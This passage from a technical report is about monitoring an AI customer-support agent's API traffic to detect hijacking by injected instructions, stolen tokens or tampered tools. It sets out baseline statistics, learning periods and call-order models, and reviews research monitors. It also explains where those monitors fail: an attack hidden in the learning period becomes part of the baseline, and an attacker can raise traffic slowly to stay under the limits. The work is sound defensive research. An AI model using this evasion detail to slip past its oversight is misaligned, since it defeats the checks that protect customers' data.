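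Bulk extraction is different because it changes the volume of traffic. If the agent reads thirty customer records in one task instead of one, the task grows from about 6 calls to about 35. At 2,140 bytes a record, the customer data it receives grows from about 2 KB to 64 KB. Both increases are visible in metadata. If the API can return thirty records in a single response, the number of calls stays the same, but the response size still reveals the extraction.

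Zavrak's study provides no evidence on this because it did not isolate bulk extraction, and its metadata detector was poorly suited to finding bulk extraction. The detector summarised each session by averages and maxima across its calls, which reflect the mix of calls but largely hide their number. It also treated all responses over 10,000 characters as equally long and did not use timing. Counting records per task would probably work much better.

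### Limits of the study and a contrary result

RAS-Eval and ATBench are research benchmarks, and real attacks may look different. RAS-Eval also has a flaw that could favour content. Its normal sessions come from eight language models, but all its attacked sessions come from one, glm-4-flash, so a content detector could partly be recognising how that model writes. Zavrak checked that metadata could not identify the model, but could not rule out the same shortcut for content. Some of the gap between 0.640 and 0.917 may therefore come from recognising the model rather than the attacks.

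The detector also classifies a session only after it ends, which is good enough for an audit but too late to stop the agent from reading the thirty records.

Abbasi and colleagues' results for metadata look much better. They used AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 synthetic agent sessions with 103 tools. A detector using ten simple measures, including the number of calls and the length of responses, had an AUROC of 0.830. Adding how often each tool was called raised it to 0.879, and a neural network that also used the order of the tools reached 0.936. Keeping test tasks out of training made no clear difference. A detector using only tool counts scored 0.788 on unseen tasks and 0.777 on the ordinary split, probably because all the tasks in an AgentDrift domain share the same tools, so a detector can't identify the task from its tools.

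A detector that read the full text scored 0.999 on AgentDrift, but Abbasi and colleagues explain that a detector could score well by learning quirks of the dataset. The program that generated AgentDrift used different templates for normal and attacked sessions, and the token "2026" appeared in 74% of the normal training sessions but under 5% of the attacked ones. The metadata detectors had a similar advantage because responses in attacked sessions tended to be shorter. When Abbasi and colleagues tested the trained detectors on another benchmark, AgentDojo, all scored between 0.473 and 0.520, no better than guessing.

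Content gave higher scores than metadata in both studies, but the size of the advantage depends so heavily on the benchmark that neither result can be used to predict it for the shop.

AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta, did work on AgentDojo without training on either benchmark. It uses a language model to judge, from the user's request and the agent's tool calls, whether the latest call serves that request. With an open model it scored 0.930 but flagged 17.3% of normal sessions. Meta had already evaluated it on AgentDojo, so the score may be too high. AlignmentCheck reads the arguments of tool calls but not the responses, which is encouraging for privacy because responses hold most of the customer data. However, it needs the user's request, which the protection layer has only if the chat page is also behind that layer.

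The content of tool calls can be almost useless for detecting tampered tools. In *ShieldNet*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) hid malicious code in tools that otherwise behaved normally. A detector that gave GPT-4.1 only the tools' inputs and outputs had an F1 score of 0.023. The detector they built, which read the network traffic the tools produced, scored 0.995 and wrongly flagged 0.8% of harmless recordings. Without decrypting that traffic, it flagged 89.6% of harmless tools, up from 2.2%, because ordinary encrypted traffic looked like exfiltration. A WAAP layer can decrypt only the traffic that passes through it, so it can't decrypt uploads sent directly to an outside server.

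### Storing facts derived from the content

The simplest derived fact is a data-category label. When a response passes through, the layer identifies its fields, looks up which kind of data each one holds, and logs a line such as "contact details, 1 record" without storing the response itself. This is quick and fairly reliable if developers have labelled the API's fields, as Chandramouli and Butcher recommend. Free text is harder to label. If a customer types her card number into a support message, the layer can find it in the ticket note only by searching for digits that fit a card number's pattern. Such searches miss unusual formats and sometimes flag a tracking number by mistake.

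With labels, the layer can count how much of each kind of data an agent reads. Labels also support limits on access. In Imperva's example, a support agent may read billing data only for the current customer, up to a set number of requests an hour, and may never export a full dataset. The layer could enforce most of these limits with a label, a count and a check on who owns the record, without storing any content.

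To count how many different customers an agent has looked up, the layer should log a keyed hash of each customer number. An ordinary hash is a poor choice because, if customer numbers have six digits, anyone can hash all million of them in seconds and see which one matches. A keyed hash mixes in a secret key, so nobody without the key can repeat the calculation.

How long each key is used determines what the log can reveal. A new key for each task lets the operator count customers within a task but hides whether two tasks concerned the same person. A daily key allows counts over a day. A permanent key links everything the agent did with a customer's data, which helps investigators but also anyone who steals the log.

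In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much such substitutes reveal and how much they preserve. They ran synthetic workflows, inserted faults such as processing the wrong customer's records, and exported the logs in 15 forms. They tested whether a diagnostic program could find and repair the fault, and whether an attacker could identify the customer. The study used faults rather than attacks, but both raise the question of whether a record belongs to the right customer.

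Deleting identifiers performed poorly for both detection and privacy. When Xu and colleagues removed email addresses and similar strings by pattern matching, the program detected none of the 60 faults that involved the wrong customer's data. The attacker could still identify the customer in 225 of 240 runs, often from encoded copies that the patterns had missed. When the log instead recorded only whether the records belonged to the requested customer, the program detected all 60 faults, and the attacker's search for identifiers did not identify any customers. Keyed pseudonyms, which replace each identifier with a code, achieved the same results. That may be partly because Xu and colleagues designed the pseudonyms for the same identifier formats that the attacker searched for.

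A second program, written independently, produced correct output in 39 of 42 faulty cases using the ownership facts, compared with all 42 using pseudonyms or the raw log. The operator should therefore test derived facts with the actual detector before deleting the content they came from.

Counts can also identify people. In 97 of the 240 runs, an attacker who knew how many rows each customer had could pick out the right customer from the row count alone, in all 15 forms of the log. At the shop, a customer with 214 past orders might be the only one with that number. Removing the counts stopped this attack in Xu and colleagues' test, but the shop needs counts to detect bulk extraction. It could log ranges instead, such as "101 to 500 rows". Ranges would probably hide most individuals and still show a thirtyfold increase, though Xu and colleagues did not test them.

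### Retention, cost and delay

At 480 customer records a day, a log that keeps full content for 30 days will hold copies of up to 14,400 records, and a thief who gets into the log can take them without compromising the agent. Keeping content for three days reduces the maximum to 1,440. A sensible arrangement is to delete content after a few days unless an alert has marked the session for investigation, and to keep metadata and derived facts for several months. *BekchiAI* (2026) describes an agent-monitoring platform that stores each event's payload next to its metadata in the same table. This design lets the operator clear payloads on a shorter schedule and leave the rest.

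Because the shop keeps full responses only briefly, it can no longer read them if it discovers a theft after ten days. But if it has kept the key for its customer codes, it can compute every customer's code, find the ones in the log, and notify the people affected. Because the shop can link the codes to customers in this way, they still count as personal data under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which requires organisations to keep only the personal data they need for their purpose, and only for as long as they need it.

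One agent's traffic needs little storage. At 500 bytes of metadata and 3,000 bytes of content per call, the order-support agent's 2,880 daily calls produce about 1.4 MB of metadata and 8.6 MB of content. Processing is a greater burden than storage. Computing embeddings is the main processing load for Zavrak's detector, although the operator can store and reuse the result for each distinct call. AlignmentCheck needs a language model to judge every step, so a six-call task requires six extra model calls.

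The delay depends on whether the layer holds each response until the analysis finishes. Yuan and colleagues' system added about 21% to the time of a normal interaction. The layer can avoid nearly all of this delay by sending the response immediately and analysing a copy, but then it can stop only the agent's later calls. This is usually acceptable for the order-support agent, because an alert after the third or fourth unexpected record still protects most of the thirty. It doesn't help when a single response contains all thirty records, so the layer should also check the size of each response before releasing it, which takes almost no time.

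## Building a baseline of normal traffic

A baseline condenses a few weeks of logged calls into limits and lists. The statistics are mostly simple, but it is harder to make sure the logs cover all of the agent's normal behaviour and contain nothing else. Missing legitimate behaviour will later raise false alerts, and any attack in the logs will later look normal.

For the order-support agent, the work could go as follows.

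1. Choose the unit: one version of the agent, with separate figures for its common types of task.
2. Choose the time windows: the single task and the hour.
3. Log a learning period of 14 days, which gives 6,720 tasks and 168 working hours.
4. Remove known incidents, load tests and developers' experiments, but keep unusual days that were legitimate, such as a sale.
5. Fit the models.
6. Check them on the next four days (1,920 tasks). If 1% of tasks crossed a limit in the learning period, about 19 should cross it now. If 80 do, the learning period was unrepresentative or the traffic has changed.
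7. Decide in advance which events will trigger a refit.

Step 6 uses later traffic because a random sample from the same 14 days would reflect the same promotions, outages and software version, making the baseline look more accurate than it will be in use.

### Choosing the unit

A single baseline for the whole agent is simplest, but it mixes different jobs. Suppose two thirds of the agent's tasks are delivery questions that average 4.5 calls, and the rest are refunds that average 9. Together they average 6 calls with a standard deviation of 3, and half of the variance comes from the difference between the two types. If both types vary equally, a delivery question that takes 12 calls is two standard deviations above the pooled average but about 3.5 above the average for its own type.

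The chat system should assign the task type, as it does the ticket number. Splitting the baseline by type leaves less data for each one. A type that makes up 2% of tasks provides only about 134 examples in 14 days, so the shop should pool its rare types.

Products don't always let the operator choose what each baseline covers. Microsoft's *Alerts for Defender for APIs* describes several baselines for each pair of IP address and endpoint. Agents behind one outgoing address would share a baseline, and an agent that moved to a new address would presumably start without one.

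A task's elapsed time is a poor baseline metric because it includes the customer's pauses. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) reports that, in 24-hour traces from three deployed agents, sessions were idle for far longer than they were executing. Counts of calls, records and bytes are not affected by these pauses.

### How much an hourly count varies

If customers arrive independently at an average of 40 an hour, the number of tasks in an hour follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. API calls average 240 an hour, but they don't follow a Poisson distribution because they arrive in groups, with an average of six per task. Treating them as Poisson would give a variance of 240 and a standard deviation of 15.5. The three-sigma limit, three standard deviations above the average, would then be about 287 calls, which is too low.

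But calls come in batches, one batch per task, so one extra customer adds about six calls at once. Let *N* be the number of tasks in an hour, *X* the number of calls in a task, with mean 6 and standard deviation 3, and *S* the total number of calls. If the length of a task doesn't depend on how many tasks there are, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(S) = E[N]\operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(N)\,E[X]^2 = 40 \times 9 + 40 \times 36 = 1{,}800.$$

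The first term comes from variation in task length and the second from variation in the number of tasks. The standard deviation is about 42, so the limit of 287 is only 1.1 standard deviations above the average. Normal traffic would cross it in roughly one hour in seven, causing one or two false alerts every working day. A three-sigma limit based on the correct variance is about 367, and normal traffic would cross it perhaps once every month or two.

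*Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) cites traces in which the median gap between requests in a session was close to zero for agents and 2 to 5 seconds for people. Those requests went to a language model, but an agent's calls to the shop's API would cluster for a similar reason, since the agent makes each call as soon as it has dealt with the previous response.

Task length also varies a good deal in practice. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks. Easy tasks took 1.9 calls on average, give or take 0.7, and hard ones took 3.0, give or take 2.4. As a proportion of the mean, the shop's spread of 3 around 6 falls between the spreads for easy and hard tasks.

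Even a standard deviation of 42 is probably too low. According to *LLM Inference Under Bursty Workload Distribution* (2026), requests to deployed language models arrive in spikes and lulls that a Poisson model doesn't capture. Suppose lunchtime peaks and late delivery vans make the expected number of tasks vary from hour to hour with a standard deviation of 10. The variance of *N* then rises from 40 to 140, and the standard deviation of hourly calls to about 73. The shop should therefore measure the variance from its log and use the formula only to understand the sources of that variance.

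Shorter windows give earlier but less certain warnings. In ten minutes the agent makes 40 calls on average, with a standard deviation of about 17, so a doubled rate is 2.3 standard deviations above normal. Over an hour, a doubled rate is 5.7 standard deviations above normal. Some attacks need to be measured in calls per task instead. A task that reads thirty customer records makes 35 calls, about 29 more than an average task. The extra calls raise the hourly total by less than one standard deviation, but they make the task almost ten standard deviations longer than average.

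### Models for counts and sizes

The simplest model is a quantile, a value that a given share of the learning data doesn't exceed:

$$q_p = \min\{x : F(x) \ge p\},$$

where *F(x)* is the share of observations no larger than *x*. If 99% of tasks return 12 KB of customer data or less, the 99th percentile is 12 KB. Quantiles assume nothing about the shape of the data, which suits response sizes and records per task, where a few legitimate cases may be far larger than the rest. They need many observations. About 67 of the shop's 6,720 tasks lie above the 99th percentile, but only one or two of its 168 hours do, so an hourly limit set this way would depend on one or two busy hours.

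Cloudflare's *Volumetric Abuse Detection* shows the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of request rates per session at each endpoint. It recommends an overall value instead of any single percentile, but only after at least 50 distinct sessions have used the endpoint within a day. If the shop identifies sessions by access token, its agent counts as one session when it reuses one token all day, and as up to 480 sessions when it uses a separate token for each task.

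For hourly counts, a distribution with extra variance works better. The negative binomial has the mean *μ* of a Poisson distribution but adds a second term to the variance:

$$\operatorname{Var}(S) = \mu + \frac{\mu^2}{k}, \qquad k = \frac{\mu^2}{\operatorname{Var}(S) - \mu}.$$

For the shop's calculated variance, *k* is 57,600 / 1,560, or about 37. A smaller *k* means burstier traffic, and a very large *k* makes the model nearly Poisson. The operator estimates only two numbers, so 168 hours are enough for a usable limit if the distribution fits reasonably well.

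Both models assume a stable level. If the shop is gaining customers, an exponentially weighted moving average can follow the change:

$$m_t = \alpha x_t + (1 - \alpha)\,m_{t-1}.$$

Here *x* is the latest hourly count, *m* is the running average, and *α* sets how fast old hours lose influence. With *α* at 0.05, half the weight falls on the last 14 working hours. But an attack also shifts the average. If an attacker doubled the rate to 480 and kept it there, the average would reach about 363 after 14 hours. The layer should leave flagged hours out of the update, although this doesn't stop an attacker who raises the rate slowly enough to stay under the limit.

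### Models for endpoints, data and order

A set records what the agent has used before: five endpoints, a handful of data categories and perhaps the pairs of endpoint and category. Any call outside the set is new. This is probably the most useful model for an agent with a narrow job, because the shop has 55 endpoints that the order-support agent has never called. Microsoft's product similarly learns a set of expected parameters for each endpoint. A set does not record amounts, so once the agent has read one customer's contact details, reading 10,000 customers' details does not count as new.

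Transition probabilities describe the order of calls. If the agent called endpoint *a* in total *n(a)* times, and followed it with *b* on *n(a,b)* of them, the estimated probability of *b* coming next is

$$P(b \mid a) = \frac{n(a,b) + 1}{n(a) + K}.$$

*K* is the number of possible next steps, here seven: the five usual endpoints, any other endpoint, and the end of the task. Adding one to each count means that a step the agent has never taken gets a small probability instead of zero. Suppose the agent read 6,720 customer records in the learning period and went straight to another one after 20 of them. The probability of that step is 21 / 6,727, or about 0.3%. A task that reads thirty records in a row takes that step 29 times, which is practically impossible under the baseline. This model won't detect a refund to the wrong order.

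*AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter version without probabilities. The system logs an agent while users give it valid tasks, then builds a graph of every tool-to-tool step that occurred at least once. It treats any path outside the graph as invalid. The rule is easy to explain to an auditor, but one legitimate step missing from the learning data is enough to stop a task.

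An agent's sequence of tool calls is stable enough to model, at least for clear requests. Yagubyan scored the similarity between repeated runs, with 1 meaning identical. The order of tool names scored 0.87 on average, but the arguments scored only 0.69, so a baseline of exact argument values would raise many more false alarms than a baseline of tool order. Vague requests lowered the score for order to 0.79, which is relevant to an agent that reads customers' messages, since these can be vague. The tests ran models from 2024 and 2025 with simulated tools, so current agents may vary less or more.

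Yagubyan also found that 60% of first differences between runs occurred in the first two steps, and suggests monitoring only those steps. This is poor advice for security because the differences were normal variation between runs with no attacker. An injected instruction takes effect only after the agent reads it, which may be late in the task.

Traceable's *Intent Anomaly Detection* looks for missing steps. It learns which calls usually occur within about ten minutes before or after a sensitive one. By default, a call counts as expected if it appeared in more than half of past sessions. At the shop, this could detect refunds requested without an order lookup. But for a single missing call, the default rule requires ten affected sessions, which is too many if one fraudulent refund is a serious loss.

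### How long to learn

The learning period has to be long enough to contain rare legitimate behaviour. If the agent uses an endpoint in a share *p* of its tasks, the chance that *n* tasks don't include it at all is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

If the agent needs an endpoint once in 5,000 tasks, or about every ten days, a two-day learning period has an 83% chance of missing it. The chance falls to 26% with a 14-day period and 6% with a 30-day period. The agent may have several such rarely used endpoints, so some will first appear after learning ends, however carefully the shop plans. To cover monthly events, such as a billing run, the shop must either extend learning to at least a month or add them to the baseline by hand.

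Product documentation gives baseline periods from an hour to a month, partly because the products do different things. Google Cloud's *Adaptive Protection overview* describes a denial-of-service defence, which needs only a rough idea of the traffic to a whole service. Palo Alto Networks' *Uncommon increase in Azure Microsoft Graph API request sizes* describes a detector for possible data theft by a single identity, which is much closer to the shop's problem. Cequence's *The Baselining ML model* covers newly added applications. RisingWave's *Detecting Hijacked AI Agents*, a tutorial by a database vendor, is the only one of these written for AI agents. F5's *API Endpoint Discovery and Schema Learning* describes continuous updates and gives no fixed initial period.

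| Source | Learning period | What the product or method models |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | At least one hour | Traffic patterns for each backend service |
| Cequence | One to seven days | Newly added applications |
| Akamai | Two to seven days for most algorithms | Calls, errors, authentication and data retrieved, by API and user |
| Cloudflare | The last 24 hours, once there is enough traffic | Request rate per session at each endpoint |
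| Traceable | Seven days by default | Calls that usually accompany a sensitive call |
| Palo Alto Networks | 14 days to activate, with a 30-day training period | Request sizes for each identity, tested over ten minutes |
| Microsoft | 30 days | Response size, parameters and number of endpoints, often by IP address |
| RisingWave | 7 to 30 days | One agent's actions, amounts and locations, compared with the last 1 to 24 hours |
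| F5 | Updates every two to four hours | Distributions of size, delay, rate and errors for each endpoint |

Microsoft's *Common questions about Defender for APIs* adds that alerts may start before the 30 days are over if an API has heavy traffic. F5 learns only from successful requests and drops an endpoint from its model after two days without a successful request. Learning only from successful requests keeps failed scans out of the baseline, but it doesn't exclude a hijacked agent, whose requests succeed. Dropping endpoints after two days would make the endpoint that the agent calls once every ten days look new nearly every time.

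### Declared and learned baselines

The shop can declare a baseline from the agent's purpose instead of learning one from its traffic. For the order-support agent, it might allow five endpoints, one customer per ticket, refunds only on that customer's orders, and no calls outside the agent's 12 working hours. A declared baseline works from the first request and contains no attacker's behaviour. Working hours are worth declaring only for some agents, because others run continuously. TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence* points out that activity at 3 a.m. isn't suspicious in those agents.

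The drawback of a declaration is the work of writing it. Abaev and colleagues give the example of an AI travel agent, whose policy would need to list every possible destination and landmark. People also tend to declare too much, to be safe, or forget rare legitimate exceptions. A declaration would probably allow the agent to read a customer's order history, but nobody would know offhand that 99% of tasks need fewer than 40 rows.

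A declared list of tools is not enough by itself. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for policies over tools, resources and conditions. Every violation in it uses a permitted tool, so a guard has to check the arguments, the resource and the context to recognise one. The paper's trained guard reduced the rate of successful attacks by 40 to 44% compared with giving the agent the policy in its prompt. Many attacks therefore still succeeded, so it makes sense to keep a learned baseline behind the declared one.

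42Crunch, which sells the declared approach, objects that learned baselines take time to build, need retraining after API changes and often raise false alarms. The objections are fair but apply less to an agent with five endpoints than to the varied traffic of a whole company. Running both costs little, and their disagreements are informative:

| | Common in the learning period | New |
|---|---|---|
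| **Declaration allows it** | Normal | Rare legitimate work, or an attack through permitted endpoints |
| **Declaration forbids it** | The declaration is out of date, or the agent was exceeding its purpose before learning began | Block and investigate |

Neither baseline can reveal the behaviour in the lower left cell on its own. A learned baseline accepts it as normal, and a declaration helps only if someone compares it with the log. Some products support this comparison. Cloudflare's *Frequently asked questions* distinguishes between API descriptions learned from traffic and those the customer uploads. F5's customers can download the learned description, edit it and import it as the official inventory. This saves typing, but the editor must remove anything that shouldn't be there, or it will become part of the official inventory.

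### Agents with no history

A new agent's profile should start from its declared limits and whatever data test runs can provide. Hirschberg (2026), in *AI Workload Baseline and Drift Detection*, distinguishes a new agent from a new copy of an existing one. His company attaches the profile to the whole deployment, so every new copy inherits it and needs no learning period of its own.

For a truly new agent, the operator can borrow from similar agents and let the agent's own data gradually take over:

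$$\hat{x} = \frac{n\bar{x} + k\mu_0}{n + k}.$$

The similar agents average *μ₀*, the new agent has averaged *x̄* over *n* tasks, and *k* is the number of tasks that the similar agents' average counts as. Suppose the shop adds a returns agent, its existing support agents average 6 calls per task, and *k* is 200. If the new agent averages 9 calls over its first 100 tasks, the estimate is 7. After 2,000 tasks at the same average, it is 8.7. RisingWave advises against sharing a baseline between agents because it loses the detail of each one. The blended estimate avoids this as the new agent's own data accumulates. The starting average should come from agents with a similar job, tools and model. In Yagubyan's test, Llama 3.3 used 3.3 different tool sequences over ten runs of a typical task, compared with 1.6 to 2.2 for the other five models.

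Comparing an agent with similar ones remains useful after the baseline is built. If every support agent makes more calls on the same morning, the likely cause is something that affects them all, such as a late delivery or a change by the model provider. If only one does, the cause is probably specific to that agent. This comparison fails when the agents share a poisoned tool, because their traffic may all change together.

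### When the learning period contains an attack

If an attacker made the agent read 30 customer records in each of 20 tasks during the 14 days, those tasks would be only 0.3% of the total, so the 99th percentile of records per task would still be one. But only about seven tasks lie above the 99.9th percentile, so a limit set there would rise to 30 and the attack would count as normal. A set of known endpoints is even easier to contaminate, because a single call to a new endpoint adds it to the set.

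For hourly counts, the operator can replace the mean and standard deviation with estimates that a few extreme hours barely affect. The median replaces the mean, and the standard deviation becomes

$$\hat{\sigma} = 1.4826 \times \operatorname{median}\,\lvert x_i - \operatorname{median}(x) \rvert.$$

The constant makes the result match the ordinary standard deviation when the data follow a normal distribution. For sets, the shop can require repeated use before adding an item. Akamai learns new behaviour only after it meets minimums for number of users, length of time and persistence. A single agent's baseline has only one user, so the shop could count customers and days instead, for example by admitting an endpoint only after the agent has used it for 20 customers on five days. Abaev and colleagues also drop rare inputs or have people review them. Review is better for the order-support agent,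 because automatic dropping would also remove the legitimate endpoint it uses once in ten days, and 14 days of such a narrow job produce few rare items to review.

RisingWave's example leaves the latest 24 hours out of the baseline so that recent activity can't contaminate it. But its query includes all older actions, even those that raised an alert, so the attacker's countries and merchants count as known after one day. The operator needs to exclude flagged traffic until somebody has cleared it.

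None of this works if the attack runs through the whole learning period, because traffic that appears every day passes any test of persistence. Abaev and colleagues assume that their learning period is clean. The shop has to compare the learned baseline with something the attacker couldn't influence, such as the declared baseline or a run of test tasks on a fresh copy of the agent with new credentials. If the fresh copy loads the same tools, the shop must check them first, because a tampered tool would behave the same way in both copies.

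### Changes that shift the baseline

A new model may choose different tools for the same work. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) finds that agents' mix of tool calls differs substantially between coding and data-analysis workloads. One exception was the Gemma Instant configuration, which made 51.2% of its calls to a single file-editing tool.

A prompt change can be nearly invisible in a model of call volume but obvious in a model of call order. For example, the shop might tell its agent to check delivery status before every refund. If a third of tasks are refunds, the agent makes about 13 more calls an hour, which is well within normal variation. But it no longer goes straight from the customer record to the refund, which was previously a common step.

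If a tool starts to return a customer's whole order history at once, the agent makes fewer calls and gets larger responses. Changes to the APIs can also affect the baseline. Microsoft treats each revision of an API as a separate endpoint, so a new revision presumably has to build its own history.

The workload also changes without a release. A courier strike might double the number of delivery questions, and so double the hourly calls. The numbers of calls and records per task would hardly change, which is a good reason to rely on them more than on hourly totals.

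Some changes in traffic don't warrant an alert. *MCPShield* (2026) uses a language model to compare an MCP server's recent behaviour with its behaviour in an earlier window and score the change from 1 to 5. The model is instructed that new domains or a different number of tools can be benign, and that high scores are for behaviour that conflicts with the tool's description or has risky side effects. At the protection layer, the equivalent check is whether a recorded release explains the change.

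A change in an agent's behavior soon after a release wasn't necessarily caused by the release. Hirschberg describes an agent that takes on a new access role two hours after a release that only revised a prompt. A prompt revision shouldn't require a new role, so the change still needs investigation. Each release record should therefore list the expected effects on traffic as well as the date.

### Refitting from release records

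The most cautious policy is to stop the agent whenever its model changes. *Recursive Governance* (2026) would suspend the agent, discard the baseline, build a new one in a validation run and reinstate the agent only if it passes. This avoids comparing a new model with an old one's habits, but it is severe for a support agent with customers waiting. The order-support agent could probably keep working under its declared limits while the shop relearns the rest:

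1. Record the model version, prompt, tool list and API revisions for every release, with the expected changes in traffic. If the release needs a new endpoint or data category, update the declaration first.
2. Run the same test tasks through the old and new versions, several times each. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends such repeated runs, recorded with the prompt and model versions and compared with limits set in advance.
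3. Send a tenth of the tasks, about 48 a day, to the new version and log them separately. Keep the old baseline for the old version.
4. Fit a new baseline when there is enough data. Per-task limits will be ready well before hourly ones, and the formula for agents with no history can fill the gap, with the old version as the similar agent.
5. Test both baselines on the same recent normal traffic and the same recorded attacks. Switch only if the new one still detects the attacks.
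6. Keep the old baseline in case the release has to be reversed.

For step 2, *RADE* (2026) defines a simple measure of the change between versions *t* and *t* + 1:

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr\,[\,g_t(x) \ne g_{t+1}(x)\,].$$

In its original use, *g(x)* is the type of outcome a system chooses for request *x*, such as answering or refusing. The shop could instead use the set of endpoints the agent calls for a test task. Suppose the new version uses a different set from the old one in 40 of 200 tasks, so *D* is 20%. Because agents vary between runs, the shop also needs to compare two runs of the old version. If those two runs differ in 12 tasks, or 6%, most of the change comes from the release. *RADE* treats a difference as a reason to inspect the request, since an update may have improved the behaviour.

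*Nautilus Compass* (2026) has a check like step 5. Users of this monitor label its alerts as true or false, and the system proposes a new set of reference examples from the labels. It runs a full evaluation on both the old and the proposed set before any switch. If the test contained no recorded attacks, a refit would tend to favour the loosest baseline, because it raises the fewest false alarms.

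The release record won't show changes that the model provider makes under the same model name. The shop can ask for a fixed version where the provider offers one, and repeat the test tasks every night to detect unannounced changes. It should also refit the baseline on a slower routine schedule, perhaps monthly, to account for gradual growth. Check Point's *Track API Discovery Learning* describes a similar delay, in which a product that has learned an API well suggests a change to the API's description only after several days of consistent traffic. Such a delay keeps a brief attack out of the baseline but causes more false alarms in the days after a legitimate change.

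## Detecting changes in call rate, data accessed and volume taken

Once the layer has a baseline, it can compare each new task and each new hour against it. A hijacked agent may call more often or in a different order, read kinds of data it has never read before, or take more data than usual. These signs often appear together, but any one can appear alone, so each needs its own test.

To put the results on one scale, the shop can convert each measurement into points:

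$$s = -\log_{10}\frac{m+1}{N+1}$$

*N* is the number of tasks in the learning period, here 6,720, and *m* is the number of those tasks at least as extreme as the new one. A value that 1% of normal tasks reach gets 2 points, and a value that 0.1% reach gets 3. A value beyond anything in the learning period gets 3.8, the maximum for 6,720 tasks.

### Call frequency

The simplest measure is the number of calls in a short window. The order-support agent makes about 40 calls in ten minutes, with a standard deviation of about 17. Suppose somebody steals its token and runs a script that makes two calls a second for five minutes. The ten-minute count rises to about 640, which is 35 standard deviations above normal, so even a crude limit would detect the script.

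Sales, retries and backlogs after an outage also cause bursts. A sale raises the number of tasks along with the number of calls, while retries repeat the same request and usually follow an error. Microsoft's API product keeps a separate traffic baseline for each status code, so a flood of failed retries shouldn't affect its baseline for successful reads. It also has separate alerts for a spike from a single IP address and a spike across all addresses at an endpoint. A sale is an unlikely cause if only the single-address alert appears.

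Burst tests are much worse at detecting a change that persists. *From Noise to Signal* (2026), a study of anomaly detection in security logs, notes that statistical baselines work well on abrupt deviations but may become less sensitive to persistent behaviour because they adapt to it.

One call at 3 a.m. is enough for an alert if the shop has declared the agent's working hours. If the shop has only learned the hours from traffic, the call is weaker evidence, because after fourteen nights without a 3 a.m. call, the agent could still be active at that hour on up to 19% of nights (at 95% confidence). Clock changes also cause false alerts if the log uses universal time, because an agent that starts at 8 a.m. local time will appear to start an hour earlier or later. This test is mainly useful against stolen credentials, because an injected instruction usually takes effect during working hours,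 when the agent reads it.

Calls per task is a better measure than calls per hour for detecting injected instructions, because one bad task barely changes the hourly total. The layer should update the count while the task is running, so that it can act before the agent finishes. A high count can also come from a stuck agent. For example, an agent that misreads a response might request the same customer's record thirty times. The layer can distinguish this from an attack by counting the different customers whose records were read, because a hijacked agent making thirty calls would have read thirty customers' records.

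Refused requests can reveal an agent that is trying things it isn't allowed to do. Suppose 0.5% of the agent's calls normally fail, or about 1.2 an hour. If failures are independent, six or more in an hour should occur about once every eight weeks. An injected instruction that sends the agent to a dozen forbidden endpoints would produce twelve refusals in one task. A faulty release can produce as many, but it will usually spread them over many tasks.

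Chandramouli and Butcher point out that some APIs refuse a request with 403 (forbidden) if the record exists and 404 (not found) if it doesn't, which lets an attacker work out which customers exist without reading any records. They recommend returning 403 in both cases. The shop can still log the real reason, and a run of nonexistent customer numbers in that log would be good evidence of guessing.

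The main weakness of counting refusals is that an agent with broad permissions gets very few. If the order-support agent may read every customer's record, it can read thirty real ones without an error.

### Changes in the order of calls

The layer can also convert the baseline's transition probabilities into points. Going straight from one customer record to another has a probability of 0.3% and scores 2.5 points. A task that reads thirty records in a row scores about 73 points, while a normal task scores perhaps 2. But most of this total reflects the length of the task, which the number of calls already measures. The score of the rarest single step is a better measure of order, and here it is 2.5 points whether the agent reads two records or thirty.

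*SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, recommends using thresholds to detect spikes in destructive operations and unusual outgoing traffic, and sequence models to detect loops and actions outside the agent's role.

A transition model checks only one step at a time, and it raises false alerts when a new prompt or tool changes the usual order of calls. Detecting a mismatch between distant calls requires a model of the whole task.

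### How TraceAegis learns the structure of a task

Few studies have measured this kind of detection. The 2026 review *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* found no work in its corpus that directly addresses execution-level anomaly detection. The closest work monitors how agents use tools. *TraceAegis* (October 2025), by researchers at the National University of Singapore and Ant Group, is the most detailed study of call order. Its system learns from traces of normal tasks.

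1. It assigns each tool a level, starting with the earliest position at which the tool appears in any trace. If two tools appear in either order, the algorithm puts them on the same level. It repeats these adjustments across all traces until no level changes.
2. It splits each trace into short chains that contain one tool from each level.
3. A language model reads each chain and writes a rule that links the agent's main action to the conditions that led to it. It then merges the rules from chains with the same tools.
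4. When a new trace arrives, the system checks whether each of its chains has occurred before. If they all have, a language model checks whether the conditions match the rules.

In one of the study's examples, an agent directs patients to hospital departments. A patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort needs orthopaedics and psychiatry. The agent may consult the two departments in either order, so the system puts them on the same level and learns a separate chain for each. From past cases it learns that knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics. If the agent sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department, the chain is familiar but foot pain doesn't meet the condition for it, so the system flags the trace.

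The researchers tested the system on this agent and on one that handles a company's purchase requests. They generated 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal traces for each agent. Half of the abnormal traces had unfamiliar sequences, caused by improper user requests or malicious tool responses. The other half had familiar sequences with the wrong content, such as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry.

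The table compares the performance of the two best language models alone and inside TraceAegis. The false positive rates follow from the published precision, recall and accuracy, which imply a test set of 300 normal and 300 abnormal traces per agent.

| Agent and language model | Recall, model alone | Recall, TraceAegis | False positive rate, model alone | False positive rate, TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
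| Clinic, GPT-OSS-120B | 77.7% | 97.0% | 2.0% | 7.7% |
| Clinic, DeepSeek-V3 | 77.7% | 96.3% | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| Purchasing, GPT-OSS-120B | 49.0% | 93.3% | 2.3% | 6.0% |
| Purchasing, DeepSeek-V3 | 75.7% | 93.3% | 4.0% | 7.0% |

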